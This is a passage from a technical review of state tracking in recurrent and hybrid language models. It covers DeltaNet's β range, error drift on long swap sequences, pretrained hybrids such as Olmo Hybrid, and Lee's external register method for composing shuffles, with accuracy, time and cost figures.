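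Layer 12 has several heads, each with its own memory, and one of them appears to do the tracking. This head set β close to 2 at most tokens, and its k vectors varied along far fewer dimensions than those of any other head. This fits the swap matrix, since the vectors e_i − e_j for five cups span only four dimensions. Siems and colleagues shrank the range of β in one layer-12 head at a time, and accuracy fell only when they changed this head.

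These sessions show every operation, but real code may contain a line such as `if random() < 0.5: a, b = b, a`, after which a reader can only assign probabilities to the possible states. A later print command rules out some states, and the remaining probabilities must be divided by their total so that they add to one again. A linear update cannot do this division because the total depends on the memory.

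If a linear layer skips this step, the numbers it stores shrink. In an example from Siems and colleagues, two states each have probability ½. A random operation moves half of each state's probability to a third state, which a reveal then rules out. The true probabilities are ½ and ½ again, but the layer stores ¼ and ¼, then ⅛ and ⅛ after the next round. In the common 16-bit half-precision format, both numbers round to zero after 24 rounds.

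The layer could instead store a table with the probability of each item in each position. A reveal then writes a 1 into the table, which prevents the decay as long as the program prints every variable from time to time. If the program keeps randomly swapping variables 2 and 3 and only prints variable 2, the entry for the other item still halves each time. Siems and colleagues derived these failures mathematically for two natural ways of storing the probabilities. They did not prove that every linear layer must fail, and they report no experiments with trained models on hidden operations.

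### Drift beyond the training length

The StateBench experiments trained Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet whose memory can fade, and hybrids that combine it with attention. Unlike the Transformers, both learned the swap problems completely at the training lengths of 8 to 256 updates. With β up to 2, Gated DeltaNet stayed accurate to roughly 2,500 updates, about ten times the longest training length, and then declined. With β up to 1, its accuracy declined as soon as problems exceeded 256 updates. The hybrids followed the same pattern.

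Long input alone cannot explain the decline, because the same designs were nearly perfect on the three easier levels with up to 64,000 updates. A lack of expressive power cannot explain it either, because Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 can in theory solve all four levels at every length, even with a fixed number of bits.

*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) offers an explanation for why linear updates fail to shrink some memory errors. Performing the same swap twice returns every cup to its place, so an exact tracker must return the memory for each state to where it started. If the update is linear apart from an added constant, the two swaps must also preserve any error that pushes the memory from one state towards another. A nonlinear function like tanh can pull a slightly wrong memory back to the nearest correct one.

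Small errors therefore add up. If every update adds an error of 0.1% of the distance between two states, always in the same direction, the total error reaches half that distance after 500 updates. The answers are right until about then and wrong soon after. This differs from the compounding in the p^t formula, which assumes the same chance of a mistake at every step.

Chung and colleagues trained many designs on S3 lists of up to 60 operations. For each design, the table gives the longest list, up to a maximum of 1,000 operations, on which the best version stayed at least 90% accurate.

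| Network | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | did not learn the task | did not learn the task |
| Gated DeltaNet | did not learn the task | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 400 | 200 |
| Linear network with input-dependent gates | 500 | 1,000 |
| Nonlinear network with tanh | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The length at which accuracy failed correlated strongly (0.87) with the point at which the spread of memories for one state reached half the distance to the nearest other state. One linear network reached a length of 1,000, so a network that drifts slowly can still handle a long list.

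Some of the drift may come from the term b_t. A shuffle only rearranges what the memory already contains, so any nonzero b_t is a disturbance. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) reports that DeltaNet-like networks with this term fit lists of 32 operations but collapsed on longer ones. Without it, they tracked S5 exactly up to length 512. Removing the term after training, without retraining, restored exact tracking in 18 of 20 runs on four groups. A language model could hardly do without b_t altogether, because it also has to store new facts.

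Nonlinear recurrent layers can correct drift, but they cannot use the exact parallel scan that makes linear ones fast to train. *M²RNN* (2026) returns to nonlinear updates in a layer designed for language models, with a matrix as its memory.

### Pretrained hybrids

Recurrent layers have a fixed-size memory, so they cannot look up arbitrary details of a long text as attention can. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to illustrate how recurrence and attention complement each other. The program stores a long list of bits, swaps five variables that point into it, and then reads the bit that one of them points to, so a model has to both track the swaps and look up the bit. Among small models trained on this task, a hybrid of the two layer types stayed accurate as the list and the number of swaps grew together, while a Transformer and a purely recurrent network got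 worse.

They then trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter language model in which three of every four layers are Gated DeltaNet layers with β up to 2. According to the paper, the hybrids Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 do not use this larger range. Olmo Hybrid matched the accuracy of Olmo 3, the comparable Transformer, on the MMLU knowledge test with 49% fewer training tokens. At a context length of 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9% on RULER, compared with 70.9% for Olmo 3 when both used the same method to extend their context.

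These gains do not show better state tracking. One would expect better state tracking to help most with code, but Olmo Hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on code after pretraining (17.1% against 19.6%) and only slightly higher after further training (32.9% against 32.1%). Both models stayed at chance on StateBench's swap problems, as did smaller pretrained models with the same kind of recurrent layer as Olmo Hybrid, including one without attention.

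Hybrids of the same design learned swap problems when researchers trained them directly on such problems, so the pretrained models' failure more likely comes from their training data than from their layers. Ordinary text may contain too few long chains of swaps, or show their results too rarely, for a model to learn to track them.

Grazzi and colleagues saw similarly small effects when they pretrained DeltaNet models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. A larger range of β improved prediction of code and mathematics, but at 340 million parameters it lowered the average score on standard benchmarks from 46.1 to 45.8.

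### Composing the shuffles outside the model

In Lee's method, the language model only has to recognize each shuffle, which does not require knowing the current state. A program then multiplies the shuffles in order in an external register, using a 120 × 120 table of whole numbers, so the stored state cannot drift.

For models that run on the researcher's own hardware, Lee trains a *selector*, a small classifier that identifies each shuffle from the vectors in one of the model's intermediate layers. The model's weights stay fixed, and one pass over the text produces the vectors for every shuffle. Training the selector requires examples labeled with the correct shuffle.

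With Qwen3.5-0.8B-Base, the selector read every shuffle correctly in all 299 test texts of 43,687 shuffles each. This is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such texts would be read without error. A repeat on another machine, with new texts, missed that standard because of the misread shuffle described earlier, which left the register wrong at 43,410 positions in one of the 299 texts. In a further run, the selector read 472 of 473 texts without error. If each of the two failed texts contained a single misreading, the error rate across the three runs is about one in 23 million shuffles. When the much larger Qwen3.8-27B composed shuffles in writing, its error rate was roughly one in 900.

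The register cannot detect a misreading, since every shuffle leads to a valid arrangement. In an early version that silently skipped doubtful shuffles, the share of correct final states fell from 80.2% to at most 1.5%. Lee's alternative keeps several possible states whenever the selector's two best scores are close. In a replay of 24 recorded errors, the true state always remained among the candidates. But without an outside check, at least 74% of positions in long texts no longer had a definite state, and further shuffles cannot settle which candidate is correct.

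#### Time and cost with commercial models

Commercial models do not expose their internal vectors, so for the stories about room swaps, Lee sends the text 50 lines at a time and asks the model for the pair of people in each line. All seven models that Lee tested at every length with this method solved all 15 documents. They include GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3-Ultra, none of which solved a 1,000-swap document by reasoning alone.

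For models that could already do the task, the benefit was speed and cost. The figures are for one document with 1,000 swaps:

| Model | Time, reasoning alone | Time with the register | Cost, reasoning alone | Cost with the register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 136.1 s | 10.4 s | $0.333 | $0.148 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 313.5 s | 28.0 s | $0.203 | $0.114 |

Much of the time saved comes from sending the pieces at the same time. Sent one after another, they would take about 83 and 151 seconds. A chain of thought cannot be split like this, because each written state depends on the last. The cost saving also depends on how much a model writes when it reasons. GPT-6.2 Sol reasons more briefly, and its cost fell only from $0.138 to $0.129.

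The register also raised the scores of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on StateBench's self-increment and swap problems to 29 or 30 out of 30. The models solved most of these problems by writing their own code too, so a purpose-built register is not the only way to solve them.

#### Where reading becomes the hard part

Tracking the room swaps doesn't require a language model. A program that used a regular expression to find the names in each line and then applied the swaps solved all 15 documents. It took 0.26 milliseconds on a document with 1,000 swaps.

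A language model should be more useful when the wording varies, but varied wording is also harder to read reliably. A selector that Lee trained on two of StateBench's formats got no final states right on a third format. On 500 free-form comments from software projects, a specially trained model identified the new value of a field in 68.8% of cases, compared with 61.0% for guessing from past frequencies. At 68.8% accuracy, a model would get two shuffles in a row right less than half the time. On questions about long conversations, adding the register lowered GPT-6.1 Terra's score from 94.7% to 86.0%.
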